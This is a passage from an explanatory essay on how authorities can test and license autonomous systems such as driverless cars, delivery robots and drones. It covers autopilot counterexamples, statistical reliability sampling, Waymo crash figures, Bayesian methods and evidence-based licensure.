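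Li and colleagues checked these assumptions on eight open autopilots. Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL consist of separate modules, while InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive are end-to-end systems, in which a trained network handles most of the steps between sensor data and driving decisions. The tests covered merging, changing lanes, and crossing junctions with yield signs or traffic lights.

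Five of the eight systems (Apollo and all four end-to-end systems) violated rationality in a dangerous way, by passing a test but failing an easier one. Such failures made up between 1.7 and 7.3 per cent of the test cases in the situations where they occurred. A more common fault was setting off when the car should have waited. Transfuser did this in 71.5 per cent of its test cases at junctions with yield signs. These percentages are not accident rates, because the researchers deliberately explored the boundary between safe and unsafe situations.

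Determinacy was even rarer. None of the eight had it when accelerating, and only LGSVL had it when braking. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when the test began at that speed than when the test began at 30 and Apollo had slowed to 27.5. Carla drove safely through a junction in one test, but when the researchers restarted it from a point on the same path, at the same speed and with the other vehicle in the corresponding place, it accelerated less and collided.

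Some results contradict uniformity directly. LMDrive merged successfully ahead of a vehicle 35 metres away. When the researchers added another vehicle 10 metres behind that one, which should have made no difference, LMDrive waited for both to pass. Members of the same group had earlier found that an autopilot could pass a test and then fail it after they rotated the whole scene on the map.

The sample is small and doesn't establish that commercial fleets' autopilots behave the same way. But a single counterexample refutes an assumption about a given system, and the study found counterexamples in all eight. Li and colleagues conclude that strong guarantees will be impossible unless developers design autopilots to be rational and determinate from the start. They think this is feasible for conventional designs, at least in theory, but find it hard to imagine for end-to-end networks.

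### Who checks the assumptions when the system is a trained network?

For the freight train, an analyst reads the code, counts six states and lists the guards. For a trained network, the same inspection produces numbers that are correct but too large to be useful. Many networks consist of units that each calculate a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it on only if it is positive, so each unit adds one condition, much like a guard. Huang and Peleska note that n conditions can divide the inputs into as many as 2^n classes. For a network with 1,000 such units, the limit is 2^1000, which has 302 digits. Many of the combinations of conditions may be impossible, but someone would have to establish which.

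The bound on states has the same defect. A network that responds only to its current input needs just one state, but if a network carries 1,000 16-bit numbers from one moment to the next, its design guarantees only a bound of 2^16,000 states. If m is set to that bound, the assumption that the network has at most m states is certainly true, but nobody could run the resulting test suite.

The firm could instead declare a smaller number, or a short list of classes such as "pedestrian ahead, good light", and it may have engineering reasons for its choice. But the classes reflect how people describe streets, and the network may divide the same streets by the texture of a coat or the angle of a shadow. Eder and colleagues exclude networks from their proposal because conventional methods can neither specify nor verify how networks behave, and because that behaviour may change as the networks learn.

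Testers can partly check a declared assumption by comparing the network's behaviour on pairs of situations that it ought to treat alike, as Li and colleagues did. One pair that it treats differently refutes the assumption, but no number of agreeing pairs proves it. Unless someone can prove mathematically that the network behaves uniformly over a class, the authority has to accept the assumption on the manufacturer's word or decide for itself how far to believe it.

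How much this matters depends on what the network does. If it only supplies the obstacle signal and conventional code controls the brakes, a complete suite can still be conclusive about the braking logic, and the authority needs other evidence only for the detector. The authority can keep that result when the firm retrains the detector if the code and its interface stay the same. If one network takes in the camera images and controls the brakes, such a suite has no separate braking module to cover, and each retraining can change the classes that any earlier argument relied on.

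## The view that a finite random sample can be enough

An authority that licenses a lift requires only that its failure rate stay below some limit. A finite set of tests can support the claim that an autonomous system's failure rate is below such a limit, if the testers choose the tests at random.

To choose tests at random, testers need an operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the situations the system will meet in use. For the delivery robot, the profile might assign 70 per cent of trips to quiet residential pavements, 25 per cent to shopping streets and 5 per cent to streets beside schools, with further probabilities for the hour, the crowds and the light. Each test is a trip drawn at random from this profile, so each kind of trip is as likely to be tested as it is to occur in service.

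### How many trips without a failure

Suppose the robot fails on a fraction p of the trips in its profile. It gets through one random trip with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trips with probability (1 − p)^n. The city wants a robot that is no better than the limit to have at most a small chance, α, of passing. It therefore needs (1 − p)^n to be no greater than α, and taking logarithms gives

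n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

If the limit is one failure in 1,000 trips and α is 5 per cent, n is 2,995. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is roughly 3/p.

Statisticians call this 95 per cent confidence. It means that a robot with a failure rate of one in 1,000 trips or higher would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that this particular robot has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on what the city had reason to believe before the test.

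The number of possible histories does not appear in the formula. A sample of 2,995 random trips is as informative about the errand with 10^20 histories as about one with a thousand. The number of internal states doesn't matter either, so the method works for a trained network as well as for a six-state controller. This is the main strength of the statistical position, because the size of these numbers ruled out exhaustive testing and made complete suites impractical for networks.

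Random sampling also deals with the rival robot whose speed is correct only at the tested distances. A critic can describe that robot only after learning which distances the testers used. If the firm freezes its software before the testers draw the trips, nobody can design the robot to fit them. For the same reason, a firm that repairs a fault exposed by the trips needs a fresh sample for the repaired robot. A robot that misbehaves after a single history x* may still pass, but probably only if x* is rare, and the licence claim now allows for rare failures.

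A test that permits no failures rejects many good robots. A robot that fails once in 10,000 trips has a tenth of the failure rate the city allows, yet it has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trips. The city can reduce this risk by permitting one failure and requiring more trips. The number of trips, n, must then satisfy (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ α.

| Failures permitted | Trips needed | Chance that a robot failing once in 10,000 trips passes |
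|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 97% |

The city has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans for 2,995 trips, sees one failure and then lets the firm continue to 4,740, a robot exactly at the limit passes about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

### Very low failure rates

Because n is roughly 3/p, a limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many trips. A fleet could complete 2,995 trips in a few weeks, but the limits are far stricter where a failure can kill people.

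Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) gives the example of a flight system whose probability of failing on a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. The requirement is less extravagant than it sounds, because Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) calculates that at one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

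They also derived a rule for an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the system will run for another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand faultless hours therefore give an even chance of a thousand more, and the observer would need to see a billion faultless hours before expecting a billion more with the same probability.

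How long testing takes also depends on how often the system has to act. Butler and Finelli's flight system processes ten inputs a second. A system with the same reliability target might receive only one input a day. If testers could run each of those inputs in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure would fall from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. Statistical testing therefore suits equipment that acts rarely, such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, better than equipment in constant control. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) similarly concludes that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in all. A delivery robot on a busy pavement has to act often, so it is closer to the flight system.

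Extrapolating from the failures that developers find and repair saves less testing than it appears to. Littlewood and Strigini give data for a command and control system whose estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time between the 40th failure and the 130th. That is less than a fourfold improvement, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the system less.

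The other shortcut is to build several versions of the software, have them vote, and multiply their separate failure rates. This is valid only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year's testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an engineer who assumed independence would calculate a failure rate of 3 in 100 million hours, less than 1/300 of the true rate. Programmers often make similar mistakes. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

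### The RAND mileage and what driverless cars have driven since

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same formula to driverless cars for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, treating each mile as a test and each death as a failure. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 1.09 × 10^−8. Dividing 2.996 by p gives about 275 million miles without a death, for 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car is no worse. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock assumed a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which would cover 21.9 million miles a year and take 12.5 years to reach 275 million.

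Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20 per cent takes more driving, about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate becomes that precise only after about 96 deaths. If driverless cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a test needs 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Less serious outcomes take far fewer miles to assess. For example, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish the cars' safety by test driving alone before putting them on sale.

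In 2016, Google's driverless cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. The programme later became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It has also reported driving over 4 million miles a week, and at that pace it would have passed 275 million early in July.

Reaching that total doesn't settle the question about deaths, because the 275 million miles have to be free of deaths and Waymo's safety page does not count fatal crashes separately. According to the page, the company has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes. The RAND benchmark also covers all motor vehicles on all American roads, whereas Waymo compares its cars with passenger vehicles on surface streets in the areas it serves. At 4 million miles a week, driving the 11 billion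 miles needed for the stricter comparison would take more than 50 years.

Waymo's record is already informative about injuries. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles, a reduction of 95 per cent. These figures imply that Waymo had about three such crashes and human drivers would have had about 58. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate, three over that distance give 95 per cent confidence that Waymo's rate is below one per 35 million miles, compared with a human benchmark of about one per 5 million.

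The strength of a crash-free record as evidence of safety depends on the distance driven. Waymo's cars had no crash with a serious injury in either Los Angeles or Atlanta. In Los Angeles they had driven 67.1 million miles, enough to put the rate below 0.05 per million miles with 95 per cent confidence, against a human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta they had driven 8.6 million miles, which by the same calculation rules out only rates above 0.35. The human rate there is 0.22, so the Atlanta record alone could have come from cars no better than local drivers.

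Waymo's own researchers did much of this work, although journals have reviewed their methods. In *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles and found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, then published an independent check, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. Collision Repair Mag reported the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo, based on 64 crashes, and 4.06 for human drivers.

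Waymo's advantage over human drivers in the IIHS study varied widely by city. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) gives a crash rate 76 per cent below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent below in San Francisco and 4 per cent above in Austin, where the institute considered the sample small. Waymo itself reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures differ partly because they count different events as failures, since the IIHS figure also includes crashes that only damaged property. The IIHS data also end in 2024.

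These miles are good evidence of how the cars perform in service, because their profile is that of real use in the period and places they cover. But Waymo collected most of them after it had permission to operate without drivers. They can support keeping or renewing a licence, but the first licence has to rest on a smaller body of evidence. Waymo approves each software release by other methods and uses the crash record as a check afterwards.

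### Starting from prior evidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation considers only the miles driven. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one contributor objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without first taking many precautions. He prefers to ask how much a record of failure-free driving adds to what the developer could already claim.

Bayesian inference answers questions of this form, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few engineers could defend one. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Suppose an assessor is willing to say only that, with probability θ, the robot fails on at most a fraction q of trips. The city's limit p is higher than q. The calculation then gives the remaining probability, 1 − θ, to the failure rate that makes the result least favourable,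 which is one just above p. After n trips without a failure, the probability that the robot meets the limit is at least

θ(1 − q)^n / [θ(1 − q)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

If the assessor is already 90 per cent sure that the robot fails at most once in 10,000 trips, 830 faultless trips are enough to make the city 95 per cent sure that it fails at most once in 1,000. An assessor who is only 50 per cent sure needs 3,270 trips, more than the 2,995 of the ordinary calculation. The Bayesian requirement can be higher because the Bayesian result is a probability about this robot, which the ordinary calculation does not give. In the RAND problem, a 90 per cent prior belief that the cars cause at most a tenth as many deaths per mile as human drivers do would reduce the requirement from 275 million miles to about 76 million.

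The saving depends on whether the 90 per cent is justified. Littlewood and Strigini considered how a firm's record with earlier products might justify such a figure. For someone who starts with no opinion about the firm's methods, n successes in n attempts justify a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next product will also succeed. Eight earlier robots that all met the target of one failure in 10,000 trips would thus justify 90 per cent. But verifying that target by sampling would have taken about 30,000 faultless trips for each of the eight, and the new robot would have to resemble them. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure such resemblance for software. They also found that for very demanding targets the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. An assessor who wants a median of a million hours to failure but can test for only a thousand must practically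 believe in the million before testing begins.

Any remaining doubt also matters more than the favourable part of the estimate. If the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the robot fails once in 10,000 trips and knows nothing more, its chance of failing on the next trip could be slightly over 10 per cent, because the robot might always fail if the assessor is wrong. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider an expert's claim together with the expert's confidence in it, and argue that some reliance on expert judgement is probably inevitable. A run of faultless trips helps because it quickly makes the worst possibilities implausible.

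### Sampling the dangerous situations more often

Most random trips are uneventful, so testers learn little from them. They could instead stage rare dangerous situations far more often than they occur in use and correct for this in the calculation. If a situation x has probability P(x) in use and testers choose it with probability Q(x), each failure in x counts with weight P(x)/Q(x). The sum of these weights divided by the number of tests is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in use, provided Q(x) is above zero wherever a failure is possible.

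Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van on one trip in 1,000, and the city wants to show that the robot fails on fewer than one trip in 100,000. With ordinary sampling, this takes 299,572 faultless trips. If the robot can fail only when a child runs out, the city needs to show only that it fails on fewer than 1 per cent of those occasions, which takes 299 faultless tests with a running child, about a thousandth as many.

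Nearly all of the saving comes from assuming that the other 999 trips are safe. If the robot also fails on one uneventful trip in 10,000, perhaps because it misreads a wet manhole cover, its true failure rate is about ten times the limit, and the 299 tests cannot reveal this. Checking the uneventful trips to the same standard by random sampling would eliminate the saving. If running children appear on one trip in 200 instead of one in 1,000, the same 299 tests support a limit only one-fifth as strict.

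Feng and colleagues applied the idea to driverless cars in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023. They trained simulated background vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at selected moments, then reweighted the results to estimate crash rates in ordinary traffic. They reported that this was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary sampling. The estimated crash rate applies to the traffic model that supplied the weights, so someone still has to show that the model gives rare manoeuvres the right frequency.

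Staging rare events without weights can still expose faults efficiently. Eder and colleagues, for example, propose to manipulate the position sensor's interface on their driverless freight train so that unreliable readings occur whenever a test requires them. But nobody can turn the results into a failure rate without knowing how often such readings occur on a real railway.

### When the conditions fail

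The bound of one failure in 1,000 trips depends on the testers knowing the operational profile. Suppose trips into low sun make up 1 per cent of the tests but 10 per cent of actual use, because most customers order in the early evening. A robot that fails on 5 per cent of trips into low sun and on no others has a failure rate of 0.05 per cent under the test profile, and about a 22 per cent chance of passing all 2,995 trips. In service it fails on 0.5 per cent of trips, five times the limit.

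Testers can still limit the failure rate in use if they know how far the test profile could be from real use. When no situation is more than ten times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate under the test profile. The 2,995 trips then support a limit of one failure in 100. To restore the original limit of one in 1,000, the city could ask for 29,956 faultless trips. Adding trips does not help with a situation that is missing from the tests altogether. If market-day crowds make up 2 per cent of real trips and none of the tests, the robot might fail in every crowd, and the bound rises from 0.1 per cent to about 2.1 per cent however the rest of the sample was drawn.

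Knowing a profile this well is difficult even for ordinary traffic. Waymo adjusts its human crash benchmark to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ between districts. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the available figures for human mileage are annual averages. Its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so its results provide no evidence about driving in snow. Littlewood and Strigini warned more generally that testers could not use a system's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another.

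The trips also have to be independent. Suppose the firm makes 100 trips a day for 30 days, and the robot's failures depend on something that lasts all day, such as a badly calibrated sensor, so that either every trip in a day fails or none does. Three thousand faultless trips are then only 30 independent observations, too few to rule out failure on 9.5 per cent of days. Spreading the same number of trips over more days, sites and robots would make the sample more informative.

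The formula also assumes that p stays the same. A robot that learns between trips has no single p to estimate, and a software update in principle restarts the count. Waymo combines the miles from many software releases because separating them by release would leave too few for each comparison. The result is an average, which could hide a release that was worse than the rest.

Finally, the oracle, meaning whoever or whatever judges each trip, has to detect the failures. If it misses half of them at random, 2,995 apparently faultless trips support a limit of two failures in 1,000 instead of one. If it always misses one kind, such as those in which a pedestrian stumbles after the robot has passed, the trips place no limit on failures of that kind. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini observed that doubts about the test equipment and the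 oracle had become more important because engineers could now run very large numbers of tests on simulated hardware. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the simulator cannot reproduce some fatal fault, a billion more simulated trips will not reduce that doubt.

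## The view that tests are one part of accumulating evidence

An authority deciding on a licence usually has more evidence about a machine than its test results. It may have the design documents, a mathematical proof about part of the software, certificates for some components and logs from earlier models. On the fourth position, the authority judges all of this evidence together and continues to do so after the machine enters service.

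Tate and colleagues developed this position into a method, evidence-based licensure. They concluded that traditional testing would not generally be enough to establish that an autonomous system is safe and effective, but they thought gathering convincing evidence would be hard but possible. They borrowed the approach from software engineering. Safety specialists in aviation, medicine and civil engineering had found that, as systems grew more complex, checking that developers followed an approved process was not enough, so they began to ask for explicit claims about the product, with evidence for each. In 2007 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended the same approach for critical systems in general.

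### Dependability cases

The method's basic unit is the dependability case, which consists of a claim about the system, evidence for the claim, and an argument that connects the two. The claim may concern safety, reliability, security or how well the system does its job, and it specifies the conditions in which it is supposed to hold.

Tate and colleagues give the example of a claim that a drone will not crash into obstacles. This is supported by a lower-level claim that the drone can detect man-made structures in flight. But a drone might detect a chimney and still turn too late, so the case also needs claims about planning a route around the chimney and keeping to that route in the wind. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and the argument has to explain why together they imply the original claim. Writing the argument down makes gaps easier to find. If the detector's tests included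 chimneys and pylons but no overhead wires, a reviewer could accept every result and still object that the detection claim covers more than the tests do.

The argument also has to justify the inference from tested histories to untested ones. The hypothesis relies only on requirements and bounds for this, but the argument can also use other grounds, such as a proof or a service record, as long as its writers state them.

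### Kinds of evidence

Tate and colleagues list five main kinds of evidence, which might look like this for a drone:

| Kind of evidence | Possible example | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A proof that the route planner never plots a course through a mapped obstacle | The map may be out of date |
| Tests | Flights past masts and trees without a collision | Other layouts may cause one |
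| Comparison with predicted or ideal behaviour | The drone clears each mast by the distance its engineers predicted | The predictions may fail elsewhere |
| Earlier certificates | An approved navigation module | The module may have earned approval in easier conditions |
| Operating history | A year of flights in similar places | A rare danger may not have come up |

Several kinds of evidence are stronger than one only if they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Suppose two lines of evidence each have a 10 per cent chance of making an unsafe drone look safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that both do so is 1 per cent. If both rely on the same faulty model of the wind, the chance could be as high as 10 per cent, in which case the second line adds nothing to the first.

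The way a system's results change during development can also be evidence. The appendix on oracles in the technical volume by Tate and colleagues gives more weight to a long record of improvement than to a set of passes at the end. The pesticide paradox limits this evidence, since scores on repeated tests can improve simply because developers have fixed the faults those tests find.

Successful repairs are more informative, because engineers who diagnose a fault and fix it without causing new ones probably understand why the machine behaves as it does. A long record of successful repairs suggests that a drone's makers understand it as well as lift engineers understand lifts, and a series of failed repairs suggests that they do not.

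The same appendix rates a graceful response to something unexpected as much stronger evidence than success on a planned mission. Such a response shows that the drone can handle a situation it has not rehearsed. But each surprise is a single case, and testers cannot know how closely the next one will resemble it.

Tate later argued that testers should also examine the machine's reasons. If a vehicle hits a tree, its instruments should show whether it failed to detect the tree, failed to recognise it, lacked the information that trees are impassable, planned a bad path, or hit the tree to avoid something worse. If the vehicle consistently acts for the right reasons, he argued, certifiers can be confident about its behaviour in untested situations. This would support a regularity assumption only if certifiers can identify the machine's reasons reliably. The Department of Defense's *Developmental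 Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends such instruments but warns that some AI components may still be hard to understand.

### A reconnaissance drone licensed in stages

Tate and colleagues imagine a reconnaissance drone that earns its licences in stages because development shows wind to be its main difficulty. Strong wind pushes the drone off its intended path and makes its estimates of air speed and ground speed less accurate. Over open ground these errors may be harmless, but among trees, buildings and utility poles they can lead to a collision. The drone therefore earns a first licence for light winds over flat terrain, then separate licences for stronger winds and for obstacles, and only then a general licence.

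The general licence needs its own evidence, because a drone that qualifies for both intermediate licences can still be unsafe when their conditions are combined. Suppose strong wind can push the drone 4 metres off course, light wind can push it 1 metre, and the route planner keeps it 3 metres away from every pole. The drone is safe in strong wind over flat ground, where there is nothing to hit, and safe among poles in light wind. But in strong wind among poles it can crash, even though it has passed every test for the two intermediate licences.

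The bounds in this scheme raise the authority's confidence by excluding conditions in which the drone is known to do badly. Suppose an army flies the drone equally often in all four combinations of wind and terrain. It fails once in 10,000 flights in three of them, and once in 50 in the fourth, strong wind among obstacles. Its overall failure rate is about one in 200, five times a limit of one in 1,000. If the licence covers only the three easier combinations, the drone fails once in 10,000 permitted flights, and a random sample of those flights would probably show that it meets the limit.

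This works only if the failures are concentrated in conditions the authority can identify beforehand. David Scheidt and Christine Piatko, who wrote the requirements appendix in the volume by Tate and colleagues, suggest measuring the "cohesion" of a system's performance. A cohesive system works across continuous ranges of conditions, such as temperatures or wind speeds. They contrast it with a system that works 90 per cent of the time and fails the other 10 per cent for no apparent reason. Restricting the wind speeds or temperatures in which such a system operates would not make it safer.

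Bounds also let the system enter service earlier. Tate and colleagues describe a surveillance aircraft intended for all weathers, day and night. Its first licence might cover only daytime imaging in fair weather and low wind, if that is useful enough to justify putting the aircraft into service. Its flight records would then become evidence for a wider licence. Maryland similarly limits new drivers, barring most of them from driving unsupervised late at night.

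However, a system gathers most of its operating history in conditions where it is already licensed to work. Ten thousand flights in light wind may show that the cameras and batteries are reliable, but they include no flights in strong wind. To extend the licence, testers still have to fly the aircraft outside its existing limits, under supervision.

Evidence-based licensure does not require a finite test suite to be conclusive, even for the narrowest licence. Scheidt and Piatko ruled out relying on controlled experiments alone for all but the simplest autonomous systems, and according to the appendix on oracles, designers do not assume that anyone can list every operating situation or test them all. Davis and Strausberger therefore attributed a stronger assumption to the method than it needs when they described the finite-suite hypothesis as implicit in it. The method uses bounds to limit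 the claims in a licence and to concentrate on conditions where the evidence is good.

### Combining licences for parts

Retesting a whole system after every change is slow and expensive. Scheidt and Piatko hoped to avoid some of this work through composition, in which an authority combines licences for a system's parts into a licence for the whole.

They give the example of a delivery drone with two separately licensed modules. One works out the drone's position, and the other plans routes along major roads and avoids stationary obstacles such as trees and wires. The drone could still hit a moving car without either module failing, because neither module's task included avoiding moving vehicles. The authority might require a further licence for detecting and avoiding cars, or it might require both a map that updates quickly enough to show moving cars and a planner licensed to use those updates.

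The example also shows when it is wrong to add up failure rates. If a system can fail only when one of its modules fails, its failure rate is at most the sum of the modules' rates. Such a system with three modules that each fail at most once in 10,000 trips would fail at most three times in 10,000, whether or not the modules' failures are independent. But the delivery drone can crash while both its modules work exactly as licensed, so its failure rate may be far higher than the sum.

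Limits on the parts also restrict the whole. An autonomous lorry might have a positioning module licensed for many environments, a route planner that can handle rough ground, and a drivetrain that can handle only smooth tarmac. If the three parts are licensed for environments E₁, E₂ and E₃, the lorry's licence can cover at most the conditions common to all three, E₁ ∩ E₂ ∩ E₃, which here means smooth tarmac. The delivery drone shows that even this shared environment can contain dangers that no part was licensed to handle.

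The parts must also supply each other with good enough information. In the specification that Scheidt and Piatko sketch for the lorry, the car detector is reliable at 200 metres. The tracking module needs reliable detection at 150 metres and the module that identifies through traffic at a junction needs it at 190, so both can use this detector. A cheaper detector that was reliable only up to 180 metres would be good enough for tracking, but it would undermine the case for the junction module. Software could check a list of such dependencies for inconsistencies, but it would miss any that nobody had written down.

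In 2016, combining licences for modules into a licence for a system was more a research goal than a working method. Tate and colleagues found few concrete ways to do it, even in the literature on safety, the most advanced area.

### Relicensing after a change

A change can invalidate a dependability case even if it improves the machine. Tate and colleagues call this a double effort, because developers must make the change work and then relicense the changed design, possibly with different limits. Under a purely statistical approach, a software update in principle restarts the count of trips. A dependability case may let developers keep some evidence, since it records which claims rely on which parts, but someone must still show that the change did not affect the other parts.

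Keeping critical and noncritical software apart is one way to make that easier. The Department of Defense recommends isolating functions such as flight control from other code, so that testers can examine changes to critical modules thoroughly and give other changes a shorter test. The shorter test is justified only if the isolation works, so the evidence for the isolation needs checking too.

Learning systems change even when nobody edits their code. Tate and colleagues propose retesting them at regular intervals or after particular events, such as a growing mismatch between their decisions and the standard of good behaviour. The new results might justify a wider, narrower or different licence. If the licence narrows, the operator may be able to restore the version that first entered service.

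Testers can also monitor the learning process. The numerical weights in a learning algorithm should settle over time, and the appendix on oracles recommends counting continued oscillation against the system, even if its decisions have been reasonable so far. According to the appendix on learning, an opponent could also teach a system bad habits while little is at stake and exploit them when the stakes are high. A good record from the low-stakes period would then be misleading evidence.

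Evidence can also go out of date when a system's surroundings change. Scheidt and Piatko distinguish circumstances that do not react to the system, such as road closures, from people who react in predictable ways and people who change their habits. In one of their examples, a lorry might have to adapt to the difference between drivers in Rome and Columbus. A long record in one city may be weak evidence of how the lorry would perform in the other. For reasons like these, Tate and colleagues suggested that testing may never really end for adaptive systems.

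### Current American military guidance

The same ideas appear in the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook, which advises testers but is not a directive. It refers readers to a 2016 presentation by Scheidt for its overall test process. The guidebook starts from the premise that no single method of testing or analysis can provide enough evidence for a comprehensive case. The Department also does not claim that all the recommended methods together would guarantee success.

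The process relies on decomposition, in which testers break a mission and a system into parts they can examine separately. They start with single components, such as a target detector and its camera, then test groups of components, complete vehicles and teams of vehicles. At each stage, they run many cheap simulations to find out where the system begins to fail. They then use their few expensive, realistic tests on the conditions where they will learn the most, skipping those where they already know the system will fail or easily succeed.

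If a realistic test contradicts the simulations, testers look for the flaw in the model, repair it and repeat the simulated tests. This checks the simulations in a way that a billion more simulated trips could not. But agreement on 50 real flights supports the model mainly in conditions like those of the flights. The Department of Defense also warns that integration tests are necessary but cannot detect every behaviour that might emerge when components or systems work together, a problem the delivery drone illustrates.

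Task-based certification is the part of the guidance closest to a staged licence. Testers assess whether the system can perform essential tasks in its intended environment, in addition to checking individual requirements. An authority can certify the system for a few tasks first and add others as it matures, much as trainees gain qualifications one at a time. The authority can withhold certificates for tasks where the evidence is too weak. The Department of Defense acknowledges that realistic scenarios are difficult to write and that judging complex decisions can be subjective. It also allows certification standards to change as the technology develops, so two certificates for the same task may not give the same level of assurance.

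The guidance also allows weaker evidence for certification when a system carries a validated monitor for run-time assurance. The tests then don't have to show that the system never makes a dangerous decision, provided the monitor catches such decisions in time. This makes validating the monitor more important, and the Department of Defense says that finding the boundary of safe behaviour and checking it in real time is a significant challenge.

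Automatic correction can also conceal evidence. Tate and colleagues cite a fault in the Boeing 787's transponder software. Developers had written a routine that detected and handled misaligned data packets, but they set no standard for it and did not monitor it during testing. They therefore did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

### How much evidence is enough?

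The main objection to evidence-based licensure is that it has no stopping rule. Tate and colleagues describe deciding when there is enough confidence for a first licence as a core challenge, and they ask how much testing this takes and of what kind, but they do not give a rule. In a footnote, they write that developers, testers and users will "know when they see it" when the system first becomes capable and dependable enough to enter service. This leaves the judgement partly to developers, who have an interest in reaching it early.

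Proponents of this view reply to the demand for certainty that a licence reflects sufficient assurance for a purpose, not proof beyond all doubt. This is reasonable, since a drone over an empty desert can do less harm than one over a town, so an authority can accept weaker evidence for the desert. But they do not explain how to recognise sufficient assurance, or how to stop an authority from lowering its standard after seeing the results.

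Suppose a robot fails on exactly one trip in 1,000, which is just too often for the city. It has a 5 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trips without a failure. If the firm may start again after each failure and present only its successful run, the robot has about a 40 per cent chance of passing within ten attempts. If the firm also made a small repair before each attempt, the successful run would look like the result of steady improvement even if none of the repairs had helped. An authority that lets evidence accumulate therefore has to count the failed attempts and decide in advance how they will affect its decision.

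The Department of Defense recommends plotting failures or incorrect decisions over time and using the trend to estimate when a system will reach a goal set early in the programme. This is closer to a stopping rule, but most models of this kind of trend do not account for changes in the environment. Staged licensing changes the environment deliberately, so a trend from flights in light wind may not continue when the drone starts flying in strong wind.

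Conservative Bayesian inference offers a more explicit way to combine tests with other evidence. The number of faultless trips it requires depends on how confident the assessor is at the start. If the city fixes the limit, the required confidence and the assessor's starting figure before testing, everyone knows what the tests must contribute. The starting figure is still a judgement about the design, the developer and the earlier record, but other experts can see and challenge it. Tate and colleagues did not propose such a calculation, but they wanted confidence to be quantifiable where possible and called for better ways to assess how much confidence the combined evidence justifies.

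## Whether behavioural requirements can be complete and judged

All four positions assume that someone can tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. In the notation of the licence claim, they treat R, the set of acceptable pairs of history and output, as settled. If R fails to exclude a dangerous behaviour, more tests will not reveal the mistake, because testers mark every test against R.

### A lorry at a stop sign

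Scheidt and Piatko's requirements appendix in Tate and colleagues' technical volume sets out six steps for deriving an autonomous system's requirements. The authority starts with requirements for the whole system. It then lists the decisions the system must make, the changes it must adapt to, the work of each component, the tests for each component, and the ways the components depend on each other. The example is the autonomous lorry, and part of its specification concerns stop signs:

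| Level | Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Whole lorry | Follow local traffic laws | None given |
| Decision | Decide to stop at stop signs | The lorry decides to stop |
| Decision | Continue only if the way is clear | None given |
| Component | Detect the stop sign | Detection rate above 99.999 per cent at 50 metres |
| Component | Track other cars | Prediction error below 5 metres per second |

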